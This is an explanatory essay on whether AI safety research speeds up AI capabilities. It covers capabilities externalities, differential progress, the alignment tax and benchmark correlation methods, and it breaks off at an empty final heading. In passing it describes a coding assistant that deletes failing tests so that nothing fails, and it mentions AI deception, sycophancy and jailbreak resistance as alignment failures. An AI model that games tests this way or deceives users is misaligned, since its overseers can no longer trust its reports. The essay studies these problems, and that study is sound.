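# Assessing whether AI safety research raises AI capabilities, and how the effect could be reported

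## What does it mean for safety research to raise AI capabilities?

The stated aim of AI safety research is to reduce harm from AI systems. Some of it also makes those systems better at ordinary work, cheaper to build or quicker to reach the market. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. It is used both to make models follow human wishes and to make chatbots that people want to use. Researchers and funders disagree about how large such side effects are and whether they matter, partly because they use the same words for different things.

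### The basic terms

General capabilities are how well a model does across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding and answering questions, as opposed to one safety property. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe them as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. They say "typical" because the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every possible task.

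One classification divides safety research into four areas. Robustness work helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, and monitoring work helps people spot misuse or hidden behaviour. Alignment work tries to make the model less hazardous, for instance by making it more honest or less inclined to seek power. Systemic safety deals with the organisations and institutions around the model. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research must demonstrate what nobody can make it do, so the 0.1% of cases that fail a test are more informative than the 99.9% score.

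If safety research is defined by its aim, a project counts even if its main result is a better chatbot. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, prefer to reserve the term "AI safety" for goals that are measurably separate from general capability gains. That is a reasonable rule for choosing what to work on, but as a definition it would hide the problem, because any project that raised capabilities substantially as a side effect would no longer count as safety research.

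A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of work aimed at safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a researcher who starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety measure. She could produce model B, which is safer than A but no more capable, or model C, which is both safer and more capable. The extra capability in C is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not call it bad in itself, but they worry that its effect on overall safety is unclear, since a more capable model avoids more accidents and can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

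Differential progress is progress that improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the encyclopedia entry *Differential progress*, he proposed speeding up technologies that reduce risk and holding back those that increase it, as an alternative to slowing all technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI. In a passage quoted in the entry *Differential intellectual progress*, they say that work on safety should outpace work on capability so that the first superhuman AI is safe.

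Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Salamon were talking about the order in which things happen in the world. Ren and colleagues mean something narrower, a technical improvement that disproportionately helps a system's safety properties. Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image-recognition models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it beyond what accuracy alone would predict. A method that meets this narrower definition can still fail the broader one if the safer model goes on sale years earlier as a result.

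### Why the line is blurred

Much alignment work tries to make a model do what its user wants, and users want things done well. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a program that fails its tests. One assistant deletes the tests so that nothing fails. Another tries to find the bug but cannot. The first problem is one of alignment and the second is one of capability, but the user will rate both results poorly, and a developer who trains on those ratings will correct both problems at once.

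Ren and colleagues write that "Humans prefer smarter models". They found that models' scores on two popular tests of whether people like their answers largely followed general capability. They conclude that many of the distinctions people draw between alignment and capability don't mark a real difference. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that preference ratings fail to separate what a model aims to do from how skilled it is. They also acknowledge that capable models might still have dangerously flawed aims that current tests don't detect.

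Training also mixes safety and capabilities. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a single stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the company's models to solve science problems, to write code and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers who improve that stage to make models more honest may also make them better at writing code.

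Defining a safety goal more finely sometimes helps separate it from general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record warrants) and honesty. They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, because raising accuracy also raises general capability.

Safety also depends on capabilities. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, makes models both more accurate and more robust. Safety researchers also need capable models to study, though perhaps less often than they suppose. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a forum post, scored safety papers for their dependence on capable models. It classed 2.7% of all the papers, and 7.3% of the most cited quarter, as "frontier-dependent".

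A deeper reason for the overlap is that safety researchers mostly work on systems that people intend to build and use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that safety is easy if it is the only goal, because developers can avoid harm by not building the system. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, defines safety progress as "our ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely". On that definition, safety research succeeds partly by allowing developers to build more capable systems.

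Some cases are still clear. A faster chip is capabilities progress, while *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that certain safety advances give a company hardly any competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Cases in between are harder to classify, and by late 2026 this had become a practical problem because proposals to slow AI development needed a rule for what to slow. For example, Anthropic promised not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it, in a pledge that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, so somebody at the company has to decide which research counts as capabilities research.

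Two proposals from November 2026 show how hard the rule is to write. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish how they divide their computing power. They count anything that raises capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, but admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that counting everything an AI company does would be a simple definition that meets all their requirements. They offer a narrower one so that companies can keep using computing power for safety, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that raises capabilities.

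The amount of work that counts as safety research depends on the rule used to classify it. Anthropic has begun to report how it divides computing power between safety and other AI research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in one week, safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company spent on AI research and development. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, any part of that 6% that also improved the models would not count as safety work.

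### How safety work can raise capabilities

At least five routes lead from safety work to more capable or more widely used AI. The examples that follow are invented.

Safety research raises capabilities most directly when its tools are reused. Suppose a safety team builds a tool that checks a model's reasoning line by line, so that reviewers can catch deception. Another team in the same company could use the tool to grade solutions to practice problems in mathematics, then train a stronger model on the grades. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a list of projects that serve both purposes, includes step-by-step grading of reasoning, learning from human feedback, and improving factual accuracy.

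A safety fix can also remove an obstacle to selling a product. Suppose a bank refuses a customer-service model because it reveals someone's account details in one of every thousand conversations. Researchers cut the rate to one in a million, and the bank signs. The model is no cleverer, but it now earns money that the developer can spend on a successor. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists alignment's ability to "enable the launch of products" among the reasons capabilities researchers should work on it.

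Safety research can also raise capabilities by revealing how models work. For example, interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a trained model, might discover that a third of one model's layers hardly affect its answers to short questions. They might publish the finding because it makes the model easier to inspect. Engineers elsewhere could then use it to design a model that skips those layers when possible and so costs less to run.

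A safety test can give developers a target to train for. For example, a safety group might write 500 puzzles that measure whether a model can plan a cyberattack over many steps, to get early warning of danger. A developer that wants better planning could then generate 50,000 similar puzzles and train on them. The forum post *What's the deal with evals* argues that safety evaluations carry "steep capabilities externalities" for roughly this reason, because they give labs new benchmarks to improve on. The author offers this as an opinion, without data, and developers also write many tests of their own.

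Finally, safety work draws people and money into AI. A physics student might read about the dangers of advanced AI, win a safety fellowship, learn to train large models and later take a job making them stronger. Whole companies can follow a similar path. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better ones. He adds that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the tradeoff has been worth it, as the head of the company could be expected to. But his admission is useful because this effect involves no technical result and so would not show up in the papers published by the company's safety teams.

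### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that a piece of safety research "sped up AI" usually means that capabilities rose, that the research caused the rise, and that the rise was bad. But capabilities can rise for other reasons, and a rise that the research did cause need not be bad.

In another invented case, a safety group publishes a training method in March. In December, a company that uses the method releases a model that correctly answers 80% of the questions on a standard test, up from 72% for its last model. More testing is needed to tell whether capabilities rose, because the new model might be generally better, or it might only have been trained on questions like those on the test.

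It is harder to establish whether the method caused the rise, because the company may also have used more data and computing power. Even if the method accounts for the whole gain, a second group might have published the same idea in May. The counterfactual effect of the March paper (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it) would then be that the gain arrived two months earlier.

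Whether the rise in capabilities was bad depends on what people do with the better model and on how dangerous one thinks more capable AI is in general, so two people who agree on every measurement and date can still disagree about whether the rise was bad.

The questions require different evidence, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. For example, a critic points to a powerful product that uses a safety technique and assumes the technique made it powerful. A defender replies that the product is useful, which addresses harm when the critic's claim was about cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure their method's effect on both a safety score and a standard indicator of general capabilities. This is a good way to find out whether a method *can* raise capabilities, but it doesn't show whether the method has done so in the world or whether anyone should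 be concerned.

### A higher score, a cheaper score and an earlier release

The claim that "capabilities rose" is ambiguous. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million to train a model that scores 72% on a benchmark, and plans to release it in a year. A safety technique might change the score, the training cost, or the release date.

- The developer spends the same $100 million and gets 80%. This is a capability effect: the model can do things that its predecessor could not.
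- The developer gets the same 72% for $50 million. This is an efficiency effect. Nobody can do anything new with the model, but more developers can afford to build one.
- The model costs the same and scores the same, and the developer releases it six months sooner because customers or regulators have stopped objecting. This is a deployment effect.

One kind of effect can turn into another over time. A developer that saves $50 million can put it into a larger model, and one that sells its product sooner can reinvest the revenue sooner. The effects still need separate names because the evidence for each is different. Comparing two models' scores at equal cost reveals a capability effect, and comparing their costs at equal scores reveals an efficiency effect. A deployment effect shows up only in release dates, contracts and sales, not in tests of the model. The researchers who stopped the bank's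 model from leaking could truthfully report no change in general capabilities, yet their work may have done more to spread AI than many cleverer papers.

### Why a funder might want a report

A foundation or government agency that pays for safety research sees the safety results, because grantees have good reason to report them. The side effect on AI capabilities mostly occurs in the training runs and sales meetings of companies that don't answer to the funder and that guard the relevant facts closely. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A funder without such access knows far less than METR did.

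The grantee is better placed to know whether a method also makes training cheaper. After a year of work on it, a researcher usually has some idea and may have already run the comparison, but has little reason to write the answer down unless someone asks. A funder choosing between two projects that would cut dangerous answers by the same amount would want to know that one of them also halves the cost of training. Even a funder who considers capability gains harmless or welcome would want to know, since it would still be paying for something other than what it intended.

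*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes a narrower disclosure. Technical papers on alignment would, as a rule, include a short assessment of "dual-use" risks, meaning whether the technique makes it easier for irresponsible or malicious people to misuse AI. Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results could also be used to cause harm. Biology policy calls the most serious part of it dual-use research of concern (DURC), where someone could directly misapply the results to do serious damage. Biology already has formal rules under which scientists and their institutions identify and report such work, so it is the natural place to look for a model, although its rules cover misuse and not general gains in capability.

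## Is a capability gain from safety research a harm?

A funder who learns that a safety project also made models more capable still has to decide whether that gain is a harm. Most people who have argued about this want to avoid a catastrophe, and they disagree mainly about facts, such as how much time safety work needs and what companies will do with a new method.

### The case for avoiding capability gains

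Hendrycks and Mazeika assume that greater capability can both help and harm safety. They compare this with the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. A person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. Similarly, researchers can't assume that making a model smarter makes it safer.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's second premise is that capabilities research is not neglected. Other people will make that progress anyway, so safety researchers should aim to make AI safer than it would have become by default. They conclude that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. They suggest a more cautious "minimal externalities" standard, under which safety research would avoid capabilities externalities altogether. They still want safety and capabilities researchers to cooperate, much as security engineers work with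 other software engineers.

Some researchers say they must build more capable systems because certain safety problems appear only in such systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already study many neglected problems, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the stronger systems. Some research teams say they have the purest motives and so should race to build strong AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep such a lead, and think the same resources might reduce risk more if spent on safety research.

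The last objection is that safety work creates false confidence and so leads companies to release models too early. One reply is that many companies lack credible safety efforts, so false confidence is a problem for later. That was a fair answer in 2022, but it is weaker now that the leading developers have safety teams and advertise them.

If capabilities research is so crowded that thousands of people are looking for the same improvements, a safety researcher who happens to find one adds little to progress and also does little harm.

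### The case for accepting them

*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* records Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, saying that capabilities and alignment were "almost the same thing" and that progress on each had helped the other. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, disagreed in the comments. In his view, what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner does not make them safer.

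But Christiano also rejected a policy of avoiding every safety method that raises capabilities. Good safety research often fixes faults that bother people today, such as models confidently stating falsehoods, and a product without those faults is worth more. Researchers who refused such work would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in AI progress.

If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to side effects, Christiano would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Another tenth working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because researchers duplicate each other's efforts and computing power matters so much. If capable AI were ten years away, a 1% speedup would bring it forward by about five weeks. These figures were a starting guess, which the details of a particular case could overturn.

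Hendrycks, who posts as Dan H, replied that researchers don't need to make this trade, because many topics, including anomaly detection and most work on resisting attacks, improve safety without raising general capabilities. He agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities determines whether a project is good, but he thought researchers would judge that balance badly in advance, since they are uncertain, under competitive pressure and inclined to think well of their own work. A simpler rule of keeping capability gains to a minimum would make it harder for them to rationalize their choices. Some companies forbid staff to accept gifts from suppliers for the same reason, though most gifts would do no harm.

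Christiano answered that gaining ten units of safety and one of capabilities is better than gaining one unit of safety and none of capabilities. He would multiply the acceleration by some exchange rate and subtract the result from the safety progress. He complained that nobody had given a plausible estimate that would justify so much concern about externalities.

The two also meant different things by "capabilities". Christiano counted improvements that make AI more valuable as a product. In a reply in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, Hendrycks says he does not equate general capabilities with commercial value. He accepts that safety work can hasten danger without raising capabilities, since companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, but he considers this effect small. So a method that made a model reliable enough to sell might pass Hendrycks's test and still cause the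 kind of acceleration Christiano had in mind.

They disagreed less about deliberate capability gains. Christiano had some sympathy for the view that researchers should not build bigger models just to study their safety sooner, because doing so accelerates capabilities more and the safety work can usually wait. Their main disagreement is therefore about promising safety methods that raise capabilities as a by-product.

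Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his own work partly by arguing that others would increasingly have done it anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this kind of reasoning a "dangerous argument" and holds that a merely plausible case for advancing capabilities is not enough. One weakness of this reasoning is that every researcher can use it by pointing to the others. If they all held back, the delay might be much longer than any one of them would calculate.

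### Methods that pay for themselves

The "alignment tax" is the extra cost of building an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one. Researchers have usually hoped to reduce this tax to zero. *The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes a better outcome, in which alignment makes the system more capable.

The argument assumes that competition will keep pushing developers towards more powerful AI regardless of what safety researchers do. Developers adopt methods that improve their products, so a safety method that also raises capabilities will spread even among companies that care little about safety. The main example is RLHF, which all the major labs use. The post quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which this kind of training improved the capabilities of large models, but models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lost some ability.

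The post also reports a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers with grant funding. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than they were. The survey is good evidence that researchers have not reached a consensus on the minimal externalities standard, but it can't show whether the standard is right, and the respondents have an interest in rejecting a standard that could restrict their work.

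One commenter objected that developers can often take the profitable part of a method and leave the rest. With RLHF, for example, they can reward a model for being helpful without also rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests. That would probably make the model more useful to many customers, who already complain about refusals. If so, the safety part still carries a tax, and competition alone will not lead developers to adopt it. The argument for a negative tax is strongest for methods whose safety and capability benefits can't be separated, and the post acknowledges that RLHF is far from the best imaginable example.

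Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could make today's models more useful while a safe version of a much more powerful system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The reply under the post conceded this and said the aim was to find techniques strong enough to change which kind of system developers build, not to celebrate every capability gain.

*Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) makes a similar case. But other evidence fits a small or zero tax better than a negative one. A 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, which AE Studio lists in the essay, found that averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best balance between alignment and the model's original abilities. Researchers would have little need to strike that balance if RLHF didn't reduce those abilities.

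In 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents devised training methods to fix ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents improved safety scores while preserving capability. Their best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Preserving capability is what Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for, but it does not show a negative tax, which would require capability to rise.

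### Why helping safety more may not be enough

In *A note about differential technological development*, AI alignment researcher Nate Soares (2022) argues that most work defended as advancing alignment more than capabilities does more harm than good. He had occasionally heard people defend their own work this way. He thinks the comparison treats all safety progress as interchangeable, when the scarcest kind is work that has to happen in sequence.

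He illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so more researchers will finish them sooner. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. People can work on all four at once, so the research takes at least 25 years. If capable AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brings it forward by two years leaves only 24, and alignment fails even if the same project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

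The model is deliberately simple, and replies to the post criticize it on several grounds. One commenter asks for an equivalent model of capabilities research. If building capable AI also has slow steps that must happen in sequence, a safety researcher who helps only with the work that can be done in parallel may not make it arrive any sooner. The same commenter guesses that Soares sees few such steps left in capabilities research, in which case his warning stands.

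Another reply is that Soares's historical examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers divide their work more easily, as the speed of wartime technical progress suggests. A response in the thread is that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it. I think this is the main crux. Large numbers of researchers can make up for lost time if they mostly need to test and improve existing methods, but they may not if they still need new concepts.

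Soares does not condemn all alignment research that might raise capabilities. He is more favourable to some theoretical work on minds and optimisation, because he expects it to shorten the slow part of the research and because its researchers are less likely to publish advances that others can use to build stronger models. His warning doesn't prove that any particular project is harmful, but it shows that the defence "it advances safety more" leaves out which safety work the project advances and whether that work was delaying the rest.

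### The effect depends on who gets the method

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because people can misuse any advance. An AI that does what its user intends can help that user build a dangerous AI. Tools that reveal how a model works help its developers improve it, and a truthful model will give true answers to someone who plans to do harm. He says advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", because companies quickly use them to ship products and build internal tools.

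Critch allows that faster progress might sometimes be safer. If computing power accumulates for years before anyone learns to build very capable AI, the first such system could use all of it at once and improve abruptly. He wants researchers to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

This advice is sound but hard to follow. A researcher who publishes a method makes it available to everyone, and may know little about how a company will use it two years later. Critch says he has no simple way to tell which areas are safe to advance. The minimal externalities standard is easier to apply because researchers don't have to predict how others will use their work, but it will miss harms that come from misuse rather than from general capability.

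### One month against two

Suppose a safety method brings capable AI forward by one month and necessary safety work forward by two. Both figures already account for what other researchers would otherwise have done. Without the method, capable AI would arrive in month 24 and the safety work would be in use by month 30, so people would live with inadequately protected AI for six months. Suppose also that each of those months is equally dangerous.

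| Case | Capable AI arrives | Safety work in use | Unprotected months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops the method | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 |
| The method works as described | Month 23 | Month 28 | 5 |
| The safety work it speeds up was not holding up the rest | Month 23 | Month 30 | 7 |
| Developers use it only to raise capabilities | Month 23 | Month 30 | 7 |

The method is good on net in the second row, as Christiano's way of counting suggests. In the third row, which illustrates Soares's worry, the method saves two months on a task that would have finished in time anyway, so the whole safety effort still ends in month 30. The last row illustrates Critch's worry. Advocates of a negative alignment tax would answer that developers who want the capability gain will also get the safety benefit, but this is true only if developers can't separate the two.

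A researcher won't know in advance which row applies. If *p* is the probability that the saved work was delaying the rest, and *q* is the probability that developers then use it for safety, the expected saving is 2*pq* months. The loss is a certain one month, so the method is worthwhile only if *pq* is greater than one half. A researcher who is 70% confident of each gets a *pq* of 0.49, and should narrowly reject the method even though it seemed to help safety twice as much as capabilities.

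Other assumptions can reverse the answer again:

- If developers would wait for the safety work before using capable AI, the earlier arrival does no harm, and the method lets them start in month 28 instead of month 30.
- If a single unprotected month is enough for disaster, cutting six months to five achieves nothing, and the disaster comes a month sooner.
- If governments also need time to prepare, they lose a month and get nothing back from the method. Someone who values that month more than the one saved on technical safety should oppose it.

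### What a month is worth now

The example treats all months alike, which was a more reasonable simplification when people did nearly all the research. *Alignment is not solved* describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took on more and more research work during 2025, and argues that an automated alignment researcher is "in sight". On this view, people need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than solve the whole problem themselves.

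A month close to the arrival of very capable AI could then be worth far more than a month today. Suppose automated researchers will do ten times as much safety work per month as people do now, and the method saves two months of work at today's pace. If the method brings everything forward by a month, including the automated researchers, safety loses one month of work at today's pace, which is less than the two months saved. If it instead removes a month after the automated researchers have started, safety loses the equivalent of ten months of today's work and still gains only two. A funder would therefore want to know which part of the schedule a method shortens, as well as the total acceleration.

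In 2022, a commenter under Soares's post thought the key variable was the time between understanding roughly how to build such AI and having strongly superhuman AI. He guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Some capabilities work might lengthen the period by bringing systems closer to what is technically possible at an earlier stage. Another commenter doubted that alignment-minded researchers who advance capabilities would lengthen it, since they might bring its start and end forward equally.

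Automation weakens Soares's argument only if it also speeds up the slow, sequential work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that, after AI takes over research and development, an inability to divide the work among many copies of an AI may slow or even prevent an explosion of technological progress. That limit would hold back capabilities as well as safety. But the essay also notes that each copy could become more intelligent and better at judging what to study, so progress needn't depend only on the number of copies.

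Carlsmith takes automated alignment research seriously. He writes that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but that even if AIs do most or all of the work, "it still matters how much time they have". I find this persuasive because faster researchers get more done each month, which is a reason to value each month more, unless they finish the necessary work with time to spare.

Christiano's 1% also amounts to a shorter delay if timelines are shorter. It is about five weeks if capable AI is ten years away, but only about a week if it is two years away. More work may still fit into that one week than into the five.

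### What each position implies for reporting

Under the minimal externalities standard, a researcher would report any gain in general capabilities as a downside that needs to be justified. If Soares's argument is right, the researcher would also have to explain what safety work the project speeds up and whether other work is waiting for it, because a safety gain that looks large might not shorten the overall schedule. If Critch's argument is right, the researcher would briefly describe who will get the method first, what they are likely to do with it, and whether they could use the capability gain without the safety benefit.

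Christiano thinks most such gains do little harm, but his method of deciding requires numerical estimates, which he asked for. Reports from many projects would help show whether the total acceleration is as small as he expects.

Advocates of a negative alignment tax have the most obvious reason to want the capability gain known, since it is their main argument for developers to adopt a method. They would also be tempted to exaggerate it, while researchers working under the minimal externalities standard would be tempted to understate it. A funder would do better to ask both groups for the same measurements.

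## How can the effect of one study be measured?

The simplest measurement a funder could ask for is to compare the same model with and without the new method. Researchers can also check whether a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule) mostly tracks general capability, and can express a capability gain as an amount of computing power.

### The same model with and without the method

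The before-and-after test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend requires a safety score and some indicators of general capability. In 2022 they suggested measuring capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and by reward in Atari video games. For a language model, a researcher would use tests of reasoning, coding and general knowledge.

On a graph with general capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, model B lies directly above the starting model A, while model C lies above A and to the right. The horizontal distance from A to C is the capabilities externality.

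C's higher safety score is harder to interpret, because more capable models often do better on safety tests anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image models' anomaly detection against their accuracy, and ordinary models formed a rising trend. A method that only raises accuracy moves a model along this trend, while other methods make it detect anomalies better than the trend predicts.

Suppose that each extra point of accuracy usually comes with half a point on the detection score. The three models might then look like this:

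| Model | Accuracy | Detection score | Score expected from accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 60 | +6 |
| C | 80 | 66 | 65 | +1 |

B and C have the same detection score, but any model with C's accuracy would have gained five of C's six extra points. A reader who saw only the detection scores would miss this and think the two methods equally good.

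The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes. If the researcher also trains C for longer, the longer training may explain the higher accuracy. She should start from the same model and use the same data and amount of computation, apart from whatever the method itself requires. She should also choose the capability tests in advance, because otherwise she could leave out the test whose score changed most.

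Small effects are easy to miss. If a model answers 70% of 1,000 test questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point gain could easily be due to chance. Testing the models trained with and without the method on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, and so does repeating the training. The uncertainty matters most when a researcher claims that a method has no capabilities externality, because a small test will often miss a real difference.

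The safety score can mislead too. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that models that do well on tests of refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for refusing harmless ones. A method that made a model refuse everything would give it a perfect score on the first kind of test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar weakness in R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge's main score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 and outscores five of the 21 models tested.

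A method can also improve one safety property and damage another. Ren and colleagues compared base models, which have had only their initial training, with models that developers had trained further for chat. Developers usually teach models to refuse dangerous requests during this further training, but calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in the chat models.

### Does a safety benchmark track capability?

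Hendrycks and Mazeika's plot compares one safety score with one capability score. Two years later they and their co-authors in the *Safetywashing* study extended the idea to dozens of safety benchmarks. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Test every model on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. Put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
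2. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the others.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. If *z<sub>ij</sub>* is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that benchmark's weight, the model's capabilities score is the sum of *w<sub>j</sub>z<sub>ij</sub>* over all twelve benchmarks.
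4. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

The main analysis covered 26 open-weight chat models. Their capabilities scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The score captured 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks, so it summarizes them well but not completely. The competition mathematics benchmark fitted the score least well.

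The Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. In this invented example, five models take two safety tests, and rank 5 is the most capable or the safest:

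| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test X | *d*² | Rank on safety test Y | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 26 |

For test X, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. Only R and S have swapped places, so a developer could do well on this test just by building a more capable model. For test Y, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 26)/(5 × 24) = −0.3, so more capable models do slightly worse on it.

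Five models are far too few for a real study. Even if safety and capability were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation of 0.9 or more about once in 24 tries, and −0.3 or less about once in three.

### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787. They count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. These are some of their results for chat models:

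| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
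| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

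QuALITY and GPQA are listed as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Ren and colleagues conclude that both really measure capability, and that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are closely tied to it.

MT-Bench's correlation with the capabilities score is 78.7%, slightly below the 80% to 90% of most of the twelve capability benchmarks. Those twelve were used to produce the score, which raises their correlations with it. So MT-Bench tracks capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does.

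A strongly negative correlation also means that a benchmark is closely linked to capability. WMDP counts correct answers against a model, and more capable models know more biology, so they get worse safety scores. Developers could not improve a model's WMDP score just by making the model smarter, which makes the benchmark useful for judging methods that remove dangerous knowledge. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that gave random scores would have one too.

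The choice of score can matter more than the subject of the test. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, which can't be answered from the text, and others that can. The correlation with capabilities is −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the rest. BBQ's creators included the answerable questions as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on them as a measure of safety.

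Calibration shows why this happens. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Among chat models answering exam questions, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the calibration error alone had 20.1%. Researchers can reasonably use the Brier score to compare two calibration methods on one model, but if they use it to compare different models, they will mostly find out which is more accurate.

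The before-and-after test avoids the problem in principle, because it holds the model constant. Ren and colleagues think such rules have been too weak in practice. In early work on image models' robustness to blur and other corruptions, researchers proposed scores that controlled for general capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks that a developer can't improve on just by building a more capable model.

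### Newer models

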